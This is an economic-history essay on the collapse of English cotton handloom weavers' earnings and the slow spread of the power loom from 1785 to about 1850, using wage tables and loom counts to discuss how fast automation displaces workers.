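# What the collapse of English handloom weaving shows about the pace of automation

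## Handloom weaving and the machines that replaced it

Handloom weavers usually worked at home, on looms powered by hand and foot, and earned a set price for each length of cloth they finished. In 1801 the British cotton industry had about 164,000 of them. By 1850 about 40,000 remained, and power looms, which ran on water or steam in factories, had taken over most of their work.

The pay of Britain's cotton handloom weavers fell by more than half while the trade was still growing and few power looms were running. A weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and about 99 in 1820. Over the same years the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000, while factories in 1820 employed only about 11,000 people at weaving. The statistician George Henry Wood pieced these figures together in 1910 from older records. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*,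 compare them with the pay of cotton factory workers, which hardly changed.

The old currency had 12 pence (written d.) to the shilling (s.) and 20 shillings to the pound, so 240d. is one pound and 99d. is 8s. 3d. Real wages are earnings adjusted for changes in the cost of living, and a parliamentary committee of 1835 measured weavers' real wages in food. Around 1800, a weaver's weekly wage of 27s. would buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average had fallen to 103 pounds. A speech in UK Parliament's *Hand loom weavers* mistakenly gives the 281 pounds as the flour a weaver could buy in 1797 on top of everything else he needed, although his whole wage would have bought only about 100 pounds of flour.

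### Making cloth by hand

Cloth consists of two sets of threads. The warp runs lengthwise and stays stretched on the loom, and the weft crosses it, over and under. Women and children made the thread. They beat the raw cotton with willow switches to clean it, raked the fibres parallel with wire brushes (carding), drew them into a loose rope and spun it. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, quotes a son of the inventor Samuel Crompton, who remembered his mother standing him in a tub of soapsuds, soon after he could walk, to tread the cotton. Someone then had to measure out the warp, thousands of threads of equal length, and stiffen it with flour paste (dressing) so that it would survive the rubbing of the loom. The cloth came off the loom still "in the grey", and the merchant arranged the dyeing and finishing.

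The weaver raised half the warp threads, sent a shuttle carrying the weft through the gap, and swung a bar called the lathe to beat the new thread against the cloth. The weaver then raised the other half of the warp and sent the shuttle back. John Kay invented the fly-shuttle in the 1730s, and cotton weavers took it up mostly after 1760. It let the weaver shoot the shuttle across by jerking a handle. Without it, weaving any cloth wider than a man's reach took two people.

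Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that a good male weaver made 100 passes of the shuttle, or picks, per minute of actual weaving. Allen uses later studies of handlooms to estimate that setting up and mending broken threads took about 35% of the weaver's time. At that rate he would have woven about 12 yards of printer's cloth, a plain cotton of middling quality, in a nine-and-a-half-hour day, or just over two 29-yard pieces in a five-day week. Richard Guest's *The Steam Loom* (1823) also gives two pieces a week, but of a shorter, denser shirting. Although the two estimates have very different origins, they are close when counted in picks, at roughly 185,000 and 181,000 a week.

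Most handlooms were not worked by skilled men. Guest estimated that it took 125 handlooms to weave 100 pieces a week, less than half the output per loom that he gave for a very good weaver, because many weavers were women who also ran a household and others were children. He was arguing for the power loom and may have overstated the number of handlooms needed. Still, his estimate fits the household that the historian E. P. Thompson described in a passage quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson: small children wound bobbins, older ones watched for faults, adolescents worked a second or third loom, and the mother took her turn between other jobs.

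It is less clear how many weavers also had land. William Radcliffe, in *On Power Looms* (1828), recalled that in his township in 1770 only six or seven of the fifty or sixty farmers lived by farming alone, and the rest paid their rent partly by spinning or weaving. Chapman thought there was overwhelming evidence that people combined farming with textile work. Daniels (1920), in *The Early English Cotton Industry*, reviewed newspapers, parliamentary reports and the 1801 census, and concluded that relatively few Lancashire textile workers did so. If he is right, most weavers had no farm to rely on when their pay dropped.

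### Putting-out and the piece rate

Some eighteenth-century weavers bought their own yarn and sold their own cloth on market days, but weavers increasingly worked under the putting-out system, in which a merchant or manufacturer gave yarn to home workers and paid them for the finished cloth. Chapman connects this change with the warping mill, a device for measuring out warps. The mill was too big for many cottages, and one weaver would not have used it often enough to justify the cost, so the merchant prepared the warp. For a time the weaver still supplied the weft, because nobody could detect bad hand-spinning until the piece was finished. Once machines made yarn more uniform, the merchant supplied the weft too.

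The weaver provided the labour, the room and usually the loom, which he owned or hired. A journeyman who worked on another weaver's loom got about two-thirds of the price of the piece. Some manufacturers gathered handlooms into their own sheds, where they could supervise the work, but most weavers disliked the fixed hours and stayed at home. Around 1840, only about 3,500 of the more than 51,000 handloom weavers in Scotland south of the Forth and Clyde worked in such sheds. The weavers' freedom inconvenienced employers, who could not tell within two or three weeks when all their cloth would come back from the cottages, according to an official report quoted in William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*.

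Payment was by piece rate, a price for a given length of a given cloth, however long it took. Weekly earnings are the rate multiplied by the number of pieces, so any weekly figure, including the 240d. and the 99d., depends on how long and how fast people worked. Allen writes the weaver's income like this:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces per week

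His averages for 1800–14 show how exposed this left the weaver. A piece of printer's cloth sold for 279d. and contained 189d. worth of yarn, which left 90d. to cover both the manufacturer and the weaver. If the price of cloth fell by a tenth and the price of yarn stayed the same, that 90d. shrank by 28d., and the weaver bore the whole loss unless the manufacturer took less for himself.

Plain weaving was also easy to enter. It took little money to start, and Chapman says people could learn coarse weaving quickly and without special skill. Figures for learning times are hard to find. A witness of 1802–3, quoted by Cunningham, said that a youth of sixteen to eighteen would learn in twelve months, and that men with seven years' experience were no better than those with less. He was probably talking about wool, and as an employer who wanted to be free of apprenticeship rules, he may have understated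 the time.

Allen, by contrast, treats the high pay of the good years as a return on a scarce skill. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Fine weaving did take skill, and even a trade that people can learn in a year may be short of workers for a long time if demand grows fast enough.

### Cheap yarn and the golden age

Handloom weaving did grow fast, because of changes in spinning. By Radcliffe's account, it once took six to eight people to prepare and spin enough yarn for one weaver. James Hargreaves's jenny then let one person spin many threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, which ran in mills, drew the cotton out between rollers, and Crompton's mule, of 1779, made finer yarn than English spinners had managed before. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, 2,000 with the first mules,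 1,000 around 1790 and 300 around 1795.

Weaving had not changed on that scale. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, and customers at home and abroad bought far more of it. Imports of raw cotton more than quadrupled between 1781 and 1791. Practically all the cloth still had to be woven on handlooms, so manufacturers competed for weavers and bid up piece rates. People came into the trade from wool, from linen and from hand spinning, which the new machines were eliminating. Radcliffe saw his neighbours put windows in barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. He wrote that families brought home between 40 and 120 shillings a week and owned mahogany clocks and silver sugar-tongs.

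This was the golden age of the handloom weaver. Radcliffe dated it from 1788 to 1803, but he was writing in 1828 about the years when he had set up as a manufacturer himself, and his figures are for whole families with several looms, so they should be discounted somewhat. Acemoglu and Johnson date the golden age to about 1780 to 1800. According to Allen, weavers of printer's cloth began to earn more than building labourers only in the late 1790s, and continued to do so for most of the next twenty years.

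Part of the disagreement comes from the type of cloth being woven. Muslin, a light and delicate cotton, was "the trade of a gentleman" around 1793, according to evidence that Chapman cites, and its weavers delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts. In August 1793, an Oldham diarist named Rowbottom wrote that weavers of fustian, a much heavier cloth, could hardly earn the necessaries of life. Allen also calculates that weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780 but earned only about as much as a labourer by the end of that decade.

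### The power loom and its minder

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in 1785 without having seen anyone weave. He had reasoned that plain weaving consisted of three successive movements. The machine opened the warp, threw the shuttle and beat up the weft by itself, and later versions also wound on the finished cloth. The lathe struck with the same force every time, so the cloth was more even than handwoven cloth. Guest thought even the best hand weavers could not match it, because a weaver who left the loom for a few hours could hardly strike with the same force on returning.

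Early power looms still needed a minder. They kept running when a thread broke, so she had to watch for breaks, stop the loom and join the ends. She also had to stop it whenever the shuttle ran out of weft. On the first models, somebody also had to stop the loom to dress the warp, a short stretch at a time, and each loom needed its own weaver. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine of 1803 dressed the whole warp before weaving began. After that, one person, usually a woman or a teenager, could mind two looms.

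Allen estimates that William Horrocks's power loom of 1803, the first profitable one, wove 35 picks a minute after stoppages, while a good hand weaver wove 65. The power loom could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, the worker minding it earned less than handloom weavers did, and the dressing machine helped. By 1822, improvements had raised its speed to about 76 picks a minute.

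Guest wrote the next year that a fifteen-year-old with two power looms wove seven pieces of shirting in the time a very good hand weaver took to weave two, which is three and a half times as much. His figure is believable because two looms at the speed Allen gives, running 72 hours a week against the hand weaver's 47½, produce almost exactly the same ratio. The historian David Landes gives a much higher figure of up to fifteen times by the mid-1820s, which Acemoglu and Johnson repeat. That is hard to reconcile with these numbers, since the advantage was about nine to one even against Guest's average handloom, which takes in part-time weavers and children.

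### Plain cloth, fancy cloth and the other fibres

All of this applies to plain cloth, where the weft goes over one thread and under the next. Fine cloth, such as muslin or cambric, used thinner yarn. Fancy or figured cloth had a pattern in the weave, so somebody had to raise different groups of warp threads in turn. Often a child, called a "draw-boy", did this. The Scottish town of Paisley alone had 5,000 looms of this kind in the early 1840s, with assistants as young as six.

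Power looms replaced handlooms first for coarse plain cottons, then for middling ones. In the early 1830s they were only beginning to be used for muslins, and figured cloth was woven by hand for longer. According to Chapman, Bolton, whose goods did not suit the power loom, had 7,000 to 8,000 handloom weavers in 1834 and 733 people working power looms. Guest listed cambrics, silks and broadcloth among the fabrics woven on power looms by 1823, though he said the looms were mainly used for shirting and cloth for printing. As late as 1840, according to Cunningham, there was doubt about how much further their use could spread. Handloom weavers in the same decade could therefore face very different competition, depending on whether power looms were already making their kind of cloth.

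The type of fibre made as much difference. Bythell (1969) points out in *Problems and sources* that cotton was the first major industry to put power-driven machinery into factories, and that it grew far more than wool, silk or linen. The power loom had also spread furthest in cotton when government commissioners investigated the weavers' distress around 1840. Silk weavers were in trouble by then too, but the cotton figures do not describe their situation, or that of wool and linen weavers.

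Ulster weavers still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although a cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave it. Allen attributes this to low wages, since an Irish weaver cost about a shilling a day and no machine could do the work for much less. Wages rose after the Famine reduced Ireland's population, and the linen manufacturers began buying power looms in the 1850s.

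## How far weavers' earnings fell, and when

Wood's annual figures for British cotton handloom weavers cover 1806 to 1862. Weekly earnings fell from 240d. in 1806 to 99d. in 1820 and 75d. in 1830. The fall averaged about 6.1% a year up to 1820 and about 2.7% a year in the 1820s. About 85% of the loss between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820.

The fall was also uneven before 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that average pay across the British cotton industry, including both handloom weavers and factory workers, was 200d. in 1806, 150d. in 1815 and 108d. in 1820. Factory pay stayed near 120d., and in 1815 there were about two handloom weavers for every factory worker, so an average of 150d. implies roughly 165d. for the weavers. On that rough estimate, their pay fell by about 4% a year up to 1815 and by nearly 10% a year over the next five years.

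By 1820 a handloom weaver earned 20% less than a factory worker. Acemoglu and Johnson give the gap as more than 25%, measured as a share of the weaver's earnings.

### Colne and Oldham

Wood also published estimates for two Lancashire districts, near Colne and near Oldham, for 1814 to 1833. The Colne figures are the weekly amounts a family of six, including three children, could earn, so they are not comparable with the 240d. of a single weaver. The Oldham figures are pay for a 63-hour week, apparently for one weaver. The table gives selected years, with all amounts except the yearly totals in shillings and decimals of a shilling.

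| Year | Colne family, per week (s.) | Left after loom repairs, rent etc. (s.) | Colne family, 52 weeks (£) | Oldham, 63 hours (s.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1814 | 52.00 | 46.75 | 135.20 | 13.75 |
| 1815 | 34.17 | 28.92 | 88.84 | 11.75 |
| 1817 | 24.17 | 18.92 | 62.84 | 6.50 |
| 1819 | 25.00 | 19.75 | 65.00 | 10.00 |
| 1820 | 23.33 | 18.08 | 60.66 | 9.00 |
| 1825 | 19.13 | 13.88 | 49.74 | 8.75 |
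| 1826 | 11.83 | 7.58 | 30.76 | 6.50 |
| 1829 | 10.50 | 6.25 | 27.30 | 6.00 |
| 1830 | 13.50 | 9.25 | 35.10 | 5.00 |
| 1831 | 14.83 | 10.58 | 38.56 | 5.00 |
| 1832 | 12.00 | 7.75 | 31.20 | 4.50 |
| 1833 | 12.00 | 7.75 | 31.20 | 4.50 |

The yearly totals here are the weekly figures multiplied by 52, because three of the totals that Acemoglu and Johnson print do not match their weekly column. Their 1831 total, £35.11, repeats the one for 1830 and should be £38.56. Their 1832 total, £30.71, repeats the one for 1826 and should be £31.20. For 1829 they print £27.03 instead of £27.30, probably because someone swapped two digits. These errors do not change the trend, but the printed totals leave out a small recovery in 1831.

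Near Colne, a family's weekly earnings fell by 77% between 1814 and 1833, from 52s. to 12s., and had fallen by almost half within the first two years. They fell by about 12.5% a year until 1820 and 5% a year after that. The year 1814 may have been unusually good, since no later figure comes near it. Measured from 1815, earnings fell by 65%, and they still fell faster before 1820 (over 7% a year) than after.

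The money the family had to live on fell even more steeply than its earnings, because rent and the cost of keeping looms fell much less. These expenses took 5s. 3d. a week in 1814, a tenth of the family's earnings, and 4s. 3d. in 1833, more than a third. The amount left for food, clothing and everything else fell by 83%, from 46s. 9d. to 7s. 9d.

Weavers' pay in Oldham fell sharply twice. It more than halved between 1814 and 1817, recovered to 10s. in 1819 and stayed between 8s. 6d. and 9s. 6d. until 1825. It then dropped to 6s. 6d. in 1826 and 4s. 6d. by 1832. From 1820 to 1830, Oldham pay fell by 44% and Colne family earnings by 42%, compared with 24% in Wood's British series. The steep loss before 1820 appears in every series, but the slowdown afterwards is much clearer in the national figures than in these two districts.

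### Bolton

The Colne and Oldham figures both start after the golden age was over, but Bolton has evidence from before 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson use figures that Bythell collected to plot the piece rate there from 1795 to 1820 for one muslin, a 60-reed cambric. (The reed number describes how closely the warp threads were set.) The rate clearly fell after 1800. Because the cloth was the same throughout, the fall cannot be due to weavers switching to lower-paid work.

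The German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz, in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* (1895), took average weekly earnings at Bolton from the evidence given to a parliamentary committee of 1834, together with the flour or oatmeal that each wage would buy:

| Period | Weekly earnings | Flour (lb) | or oatmeal (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s. 8d. | 100 | 142 |
| 1804–11 | 20s. 0d. | 79 | 115 |
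| 1811–18 | 14s. 7d. | 60 | 79 |
| 1818–25 | 8s. 9d. | 48 | 64 |
| 1825–32 | 6s. 4d. | 38 | 48 |

Bolton weavers had already lost a quarter of their money earnings by 1804–11, when Wood's series begins. The largest percentage drop, 40%, came between 1811–18 and 1818–25, which fits the rough estimate that pay fell fastest just after 1815.

The Bolton averages are also very close to Wood's figures for Britain: 240d. in 1804–11 against his 240d. in 1806, 105d. in 1818–25 against 99d. in 1820, and 76d. in 1825–32 against 75d. in 1830. But Wood took much of his information from parliamentary inquiries, so the two sets of figures may partly rest on the same evidence, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation.

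### What the wages would buy

The food measure in the 1835 committee's report seems to describe the same Bolton weavers, since its amounts of flour and oatmeal for 1797–1804 match the table's exactly. Its figure of 281 pounds for those years is the simple average of four weights, one for each food.

Potatoes account for 826 of the 1,123 pounds that went into this average, or nearly three-quarters, because a penny bought so many of them. Without potatoes the average would be 99 pounds. They also make the fall larger. The committee's average dropped by 63%, to 103 pounds in 1818–25, while the flour that a wage would buy dropped by 52% and the oatmeal by 55%. To produce that average, the weight of potatoes must have fallen by roughly two-thirds, about as much as the money wage. Potatoes had therefore hardly become cheaper, whereas the price of flour had fallen by about a third.

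A weaver could therefore afford about half as much flour around 1820 as around 1800, or about a third as many potatoes. Cottage weavers ate almost nothing except potatoes and oatmeal, according to the official reports that Schulze-Gaevernitz used.

John Maxwell gave a later figure in the speech, recorded by UK Parliament, in which he mistook the 281 pounds for flour. He said that by 1834 the same weaver earned 5s. 6d. a week and could buy only 81 pounds. This cannot be flour either, because 5s. 6d. would have bought about 33 pounds of flour at the price implied by the Bolton figures for 1825–32. If 81 pounds is another average of the four foods, the amount a week's earnings could buy had fallen 71% since 1797.

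Food is only part of the cost of living, so historians prefer an index that also covers rent, fuel and clothing. The two leading indexes for this period, by Allen and by Gregory Clark, differ most over bread. Allen uses shop prices for a standard loaf defined by law. Clark suspects that the quality of bread declined, and estimates its price from the price of wheat. In Clark's index, prices reach a lower peak around 1815 and fall quickly after 1820. The difference between the indexes matters a great deal in the dispute over real wages across the whole economy, but much less for weavers up to 1820.

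Using Allen's index, Acemoglu and Johnson find that the real wages of cotton factory workers fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820, although their money wages rose slightly. This implies that prices rose by around 14%. On that estimate, the weavers' 59% fall in money earnings was a fall of about 64% in real terms.

With Clark's index, Acemoglu and Johnson still find a large fall for weavers and only small gains for factory workers, though they do not put a percentage on either. For the weavers' real loss to be less than half, prices would have to have fallen by more than 17% between 1806 and 1820. Factory workers' real wages would then have risen by about a quarter, which is too much to count as a small gain. On Wood's pay figures, then, weavers' real wages more than halved whichever index is right.

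Weavers' real earnings in the 1820s are less certain. Their money pay fell by 24% over the decade in Wood's series, but prices also fell rapidly in Clark's index, which could offset a good part of the loss. The Bolton figures suggest that lower prices did not offset all of it, since a week's wage bought about a fifth less flour and a quarter less oatmeal in 1825–32 than in 1818–25.

### The reliability of the pay evidence

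Piece rates are better recorded than earnings, but they do not alone show what weavers earned, because output varied enormously. Allen points out that Wood and the other compilers of weekly earnings usually recorded the income of a "good" or "ordinary" weaver, not an average that included part-time weavers and children. Going by Guest's output figures, an average handloom brought in perhaps 40% of what a very good weaver earned.

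So 240d. was probably well above what most looms earned. This does not affect the percentage fall, as long as the compilers had the same kind of weaver in mind throughout. If they described good weavers in the early years and ordinary ones in the later years, they exaggerated the fall. The Bolton muslin rate is a useful check because it does not depend on who was weaving.

Allen calculated his own estimates from the prices of cloth and yarn rather than from reports of what weavers earned. They show the same surge from the late 1790s, and he regards them as corroborating the contemporary estimates. They support the timing of the surge better than the level of earnings. In 1800–14, a piece of printer's cloth sold for 90d. more than its yarn cost. At just over two pieces a week, that margin comes to 190d. a week, from which the manufacturer still had to take his share.

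Allen's weaver therefore averaged less than 190d. a week over those years, while Wood gives 240d. for 1806. Allen's assumption of a short working week may explain some of the gap. Wood's figure may also reflect finer cloth or a better year than most. If 190d. is nearer the truth for plain cloth, earnings fell by 48% in money terms, not 59%, to Wood's 99d. in 1820. Adjusted for the rise in prices that Allen gives, the fall would be about 54%. Because 190d. is an upper limit, the real loss for these weavers may have been somewhat less than half.

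Wood's geographical coverage was also thin. Brown, in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* (1990), notes that the wage series he takes from Wood relies on Manchester data before 1833. It also rests on the assumption that the pay gap between south-east and north-east Lancashire was the same from 1806 onwards as in 1833. The handloom evidence does not fit that assumption very well, because between 1814 and 1820 earnings fell nearly twice as fast near Colne, in the north-east, as near Oldham, in the south-east. If Wood built his handloom series in the same way, it may understate the early losses in the north-east.

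#### Longer hours and idle looms

Weavers worked longer hours to make up for lower piece rates, so the fall in their weekly earnings understates the fall in their hourly pay. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes them lengthening their hours in the hope of keeping their old income and sinking deeper into poverty. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, some historians have suggested that golden-age weavers earned 40s. for a four-day week, whereas by the 1830s the general view was that they worked six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day. The 40s. looks high beside the Bolton average of 26s. 8d., but Maxwell's witness also said he worked two hours a day more in 1834 than in 1797, for about a fifth of the money.

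The Colne figures also leave out weeks without work. They show what a family could earn, and the yearly totals assume 52 weeks of work. In east Lancashire during the depression of 1825–27, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, perhaps 50% to 75% of handloom weavers were short of work or had none. A Colne family with work for only half of 1826 would have earned about £15, instead of the £31 in the table.

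Pay was low in the early 1830s even when weavers had full work. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, describes a survey of 246 families (1,381 people) at Padiham in Lancashire in January 1833. All but four of those able to work were fully employed, yet wages came to only 1s. 9⅜d. a head per week. This was about 10s. per family, compared with 12s. near Colne in the same year.

The Padiham families were slightly smaller, so it is fairer to compare the estimates per person, which are nearly the same. After paying for rent, fuel, light and loom repairs, the Padiham families had about 15¼d. a head for food and clothing, and the Colne family of six had 15½d. after a similar deduction.

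#### Evidence from petitioners

The Padiham survey reached the House of Commons as part of a petition about distress. Like much of the other evidence, it may overstate the hardship, because Parliament investigated handloom weaving at the weavers' request, and they had every reason to make their situation sound as bad as possible. But other people gave a similar account. Hansard records three petitions from the Bolton area in March 1834 asking for an inquiry into the weavers' distress. About 10,000 people signed one of them, local magistrates and clergy another, and forty-five manufacturers the third.

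The manufacturers had their own interest in the matter, because some of them were losing money to rivals who paid even less. Charles Poulett Thomson's view is stronger evidence, because he was the minister who opposed Maxwell's bill to regulate weavers' wages. In the debate recorded by UK Parliament, he attacked the proposed remedy and dismissed the committee's three volumes of evidence as of little use, but he said that the government did not underrate the weavers' suffering.

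People argued about the exact figures. On another occasion, according to Hansard, Maxwell answered a claim that weavers' wages had risen by 10% to 12% and that their distress had nearly passed. He said weavers of plain cloth had been clearing less than 5s. a week on average. Even if the claimed rise was real, it would have added about 6d. a week.

#### The choice of starting year

The starting year changes the result more than any of these problems. From Wood's 240d. in 1806, weekly earnings fell 59% in money terms, to 99d. in 1820. Bolton weavers' earnings fell 67% between 1797–1804 and 1818–25. If golden-age weavers really earned 40s. a week, the fall to 99d. was 79%. All three comparisons begin during or soon after a boom. Cunningham writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that payments for cotton weaving had reached an unprecedented level in the boom and that farmers had to raise wages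 to keep their workers.

Allen finds that in 1768, before the boom, a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Clark's averages for England, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, give a builder's helper about 15d. a day in the 1770s, or 91d. for six days. If weavers earned roughly that, their 99d. in 1820 was slightly more, in money terms, than they had earned before the boom.

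But a weaver's pay bought much less in 1820 than in the 1770s. Farm wages nearly doubled between the 1770s and the 1810s, and Acemoglu and Johnson judge that this rise only roughly kept up with prices. On that basis, a weaver's pay in 1820 would have bought between half and two-thirds as much as before. This calculation is rough and compares a national average with the pay of Lancashire weavers, but it suggests that part of the fall after 1800 was the end of a boom, and that by 1820 weavers were also a good deal poorer than they had been before the boom began.

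## How fast the power loom spread

In 1820, 35 years after Cartwright first patented a power loom, Britain had about 14,150 power looms and 240,000 cotton handloom weavers. The weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half, but their number took about another twenty years to halve.

### Four dates

How long the change took depends on which dates one measures between. The four that matter are the first patent, the first commercial success, the start of rapid diffusion (the spread of a machine through an industry after it first works commercially), and the date by which the number of handloom weavers had fallen by half.

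Cartwright took out his first power-loom patent on 4 April 1785, but the machine was not useful. In a letter printed in Baines's *The Cotton Manufacture* (1835), he admitted that it needed two powerful men, who could work it only slowly and for a short time. He then went to see how other people wove, redesigned the loom, and took out his last weaving patent in August 1787.

The first commercial success is harder to date, but 1806 is probably the best choice. Guest thought the experiment succeeded with a group of factories around Manchester, the first of them built that year. Cartwright's own factory at Doncaster had failed, and the Grimshaws' steam-powered weaving factory in Manchester, built about 1790, had burned down before it paid. In 1801 John Monteith fitted up a mill with 200 power looms at Pollokshaws, near Glasgow. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* cites Baines and treats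 the Glasgow mills of that year as the first to use the machine to advantage, but Baines wrote that Monteith's business took several years to pay. Chapman also calls a Pollokshaws factory a financial failure for many years.

Rapid diffusion could start in 1824, when a boom in factory building began. The number of handloom weavers fell to half its peak around 1840. These dates give six different answers:

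| Starting from | To commercial success (1806) | To rapid diffusion (1824) | To half the weavers gone (1840) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patent (1785) | 21 years | 39 years | 55 years |
| Commercial success (1806) | – | 18 years | 34 years |
| Rapid diffusion (1824) | – | – | 16 years |

So two writers could agree on all the facts while one says the power loom took over half a century and the other says it took sixteen years. The choice of 1824 is also debatable, because the number of power looms was already growing quickly after 1813. If rapid diffusion began then, it came only seven years after commercial success and 27 years before the halving. Anyone who uses the weavers as a precedent for AI has to say which interval they mean.

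### Counting the looms

Factory inspectors made the first official count of power looms in 1835. The earlier figures are estimates, several of them by the Manchester cotton spinner John Kennedy. Baines and Chapman give these totals:

| Year | England | Scotland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | – | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 12,150 | 2,000 | 14,150 |
| 1829 | 45,500 | 10,000 | 55,500 |
| 1833 | 85,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |

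Chapman gives a total of 116,801 power looms for 1835, some of them in Ireland. That total probably includes looms for wool and silk, since the inspectors found about 108,000 power looms weaving cotton. Either way, the official count suggests that the estimate of 100,000 for 1833 was about right.

If the number of looms grew at a steady rate between two counts, the time it took to double is:

doubling time = years between counts × ln 2 ÷ ln (later count ÷ earlier count)

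The number of power looms grew 5.9-fold from 1813 to 1820, doubling every 2.7 years, and 7.1-fold from 1820 to 1833, doubling every 4.6 years. Although the doubling time lengthened, factories added more looms per year in the second period, about 6,600 compared with about 1,700 in the first.

Growth was uneven, however. According to Baines, English manufacturers greatly increased their number of power looms in the speculative years 1824 and 1825, built comparatively few power-loom mills until 1832, and then started building again. By 1834 Lancashire machine-makers could not keep up with orders. William Greg, a mill owner at Bury, told a parliamentary committee in 1833 that he knew of nobody building a spinning mill without a power-loom mill attached.

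Wood's employment figures, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, show the same burst. Factory weaving employed 15,000 people in 1823, 45,000 in 1824 and 49,000 in 1825, but only 56,000 in 1831. A tripling in one year is hard to believe, and Wood may have switched sources in 1824, but the boom and the lull after it agree with Baines.

The 1829 count is probably too low. Glasgow manufacturers alone were running 10,783 power looms in 1828 and preparing another 2,060, which is more than Kennedy's figure for all of Scotland a year later. Wood's figures also suggest an undercount. They imply about 1.3 looms per factory weaving worker in both 1820 and 1833, and at that ratio the 49,000 workers of 1825 would have had about 64,000 looms.

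Guest wrote in 1823 that Britain had "not less than ten thousand" steam looms, well below the 14,150 that Kennedy gave for 1820. If 10,000 was the true number in 1823, looms doubled only every 4.9 years up to then and every 3 years afterwards, so growth sped up instead of slowing down. But Guest was giving a minimum, and his local figures show fast early growth. In Manchester, Stockport and nearby towns, he counted about 2,000 looms in 14 factories in 1818 and 5,732 in 32 factories in 1821, a doubling about every two years.

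After 1835 the number of power looms kept growing, though at a slower percentage rate. The factory inspector Leonard Horner reported in 1845 that the number in his district had more than doubled in ten years, to 142,950, nearly all for cotton. By 1870 the cotton industry had about 440,000, according to Chapman.

### The number of handloom weavers

Wood's estimates for the British cotton industry, again from Acemoglu and Johnson, are in thousands of people. A dash means he gave no figure.

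| Year | Factory weaving | All factory workers | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | – | 60 | 108 |
| 1801 | – | 83 | 164 |
| 1806 | few | 90 | 184 |
| 1813 | 3 | 107 | 212 |
| 1820 | 11 | 126 | 240 |
| 1825 | 49 | 173 | 240 |
| 1831 | 56 | 187 | 240 |
| 1833 | 75 | 208 | 213 |
| 1835 | – | 220 | 188 |
| 1839 | – | 259 | 135 |
| 1847 | – | 277 | 53 |
| 1850 | – | 331 | 40 |
| 1856 | – | 379 | 23 |
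| 1862 | – | 452 | 3 |

The number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Wood's table then gives exactly 240,000 for every year listed up to 1831. Kennedy's estimate for 1820 is the same, so Wood probably carried one old figure forward for lack of a better one. The table therefore cannot show whether the workforce rose, fell or stayed level during the 1820s. Once the decline began, it accelerated from about 6% a year in 1831–33 to 11% a year between 1839 and 1847.

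Baines did not think the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain had declined by 1834. He put it at 250,000 or more, while Wood's figures for 1833 and 1835 imply about 200,000. Manufacturers who gave evidence in 1833 were just as divided. James Grimshaw of Colne said 250,000 and George Smith of Manchester said 200,000.

Baines sided with Grimshaw because evidence from Glasgow suggested that Scotland had 45,000 to 50,000 cotton handloom weavers, and he assumed that England had at least four times as many. Nobody had counted the English weavers. The multiple of four was his own cautious guess, based on the relative size of the two countries' cotton industries. His estimate is weak evidence against Wood's figure, though Wood's is not much better founded. If Baines was right, the decline started later and was steeper, but the number of weavers would still have halved in about 1840, given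 Wood's figure of 135,000 for 1839.

William Hickson, an assistant commissioner who investigated the trade for the government, casts doubt on that later figure too. In an 1840 report quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, he expressed surprise that the number of cotton handlooms was "almost as great as at any former period". If so, the halving came well after 1840. But Hickson relied on what people told him rather than on a count, and he was writing about looms, some of which may have stood idle much of the time. He also believed that young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce near its peak. Wood's figure for 1839 is more plausible, but the halving could easily have come a few years after 1840.

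Some accounts of the period give totals of 400,000 to 500,000 handloom weavers, but these include people weaving wool, linen and silk. Comparing these totals with Wood's 40,000 for 1850, which covers cotton only, would greatly exaggerate the fall. Even the cotton figures depend on who counts as a weaver, because another 50,000 people, many of them relatives, may have helped the weavers without being counted.

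### Why it took so long

The first obstacle was that each power loom had to stop while someone dressed the warp, so the factory saved no labour.

William Radcliffe, the Stockport manufacturer, set out to solve the problem. He was alarmed that Britain was exporting yarn for foreigners to weave, and wanted English weaving to catch up with spinning. On 2 January 1802 he shut himself up in his mill with a group of weavers, joiners and turners, and they experimented for two years. Thomas Johnson, a young weaver whom the others called "the conjuror", had most of the ideas. Their machine passed the warp through starch, between rollers that squeezed out the moisture, and over steam-heated cylinders, while brushes smoothed the threads and fans dried them. According to Baines, Johnson received £50 for his part, and Radcliffe went bankrupt two or three times.

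Dressing machines came into use slowly. Britain had no more than a hundred of them in 1813, or one for every 24 power looms.

Weak yarn was another difficulty, because the minder had to stop the loom for every broken thread. Guest listed poor yarn among the reasons for the Manchester failure of 1790, and thought the much better yarn of 1806 helped the later factories succeed. The power loom thus depended on progress in spinning, which its inventors did not control.

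The loom's construction also slowed its spread. Early power looms had wooden frames, which probably did not stand up well to constant hard blows from the lathe. William Horrocks of Stockport took out patents in 1803, 1805 and 1813 and improved how the loom wound on finished cloth. By the 1830s looms of his type were made entirely of iron and were compact enough that one room could hold several hundred. Horrocks, too, failed in business, which Baines says delayed the adoption of his machine.

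In 1822 the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented a cast-iron loom with accurately machined parts, which was more reliable and easier to adjust. The building boom began two years later. The timing suggests that better looms helped cause it, but speculation was widespread in the mid-1820s, and manufacturers would probably have bought more looms anyway.

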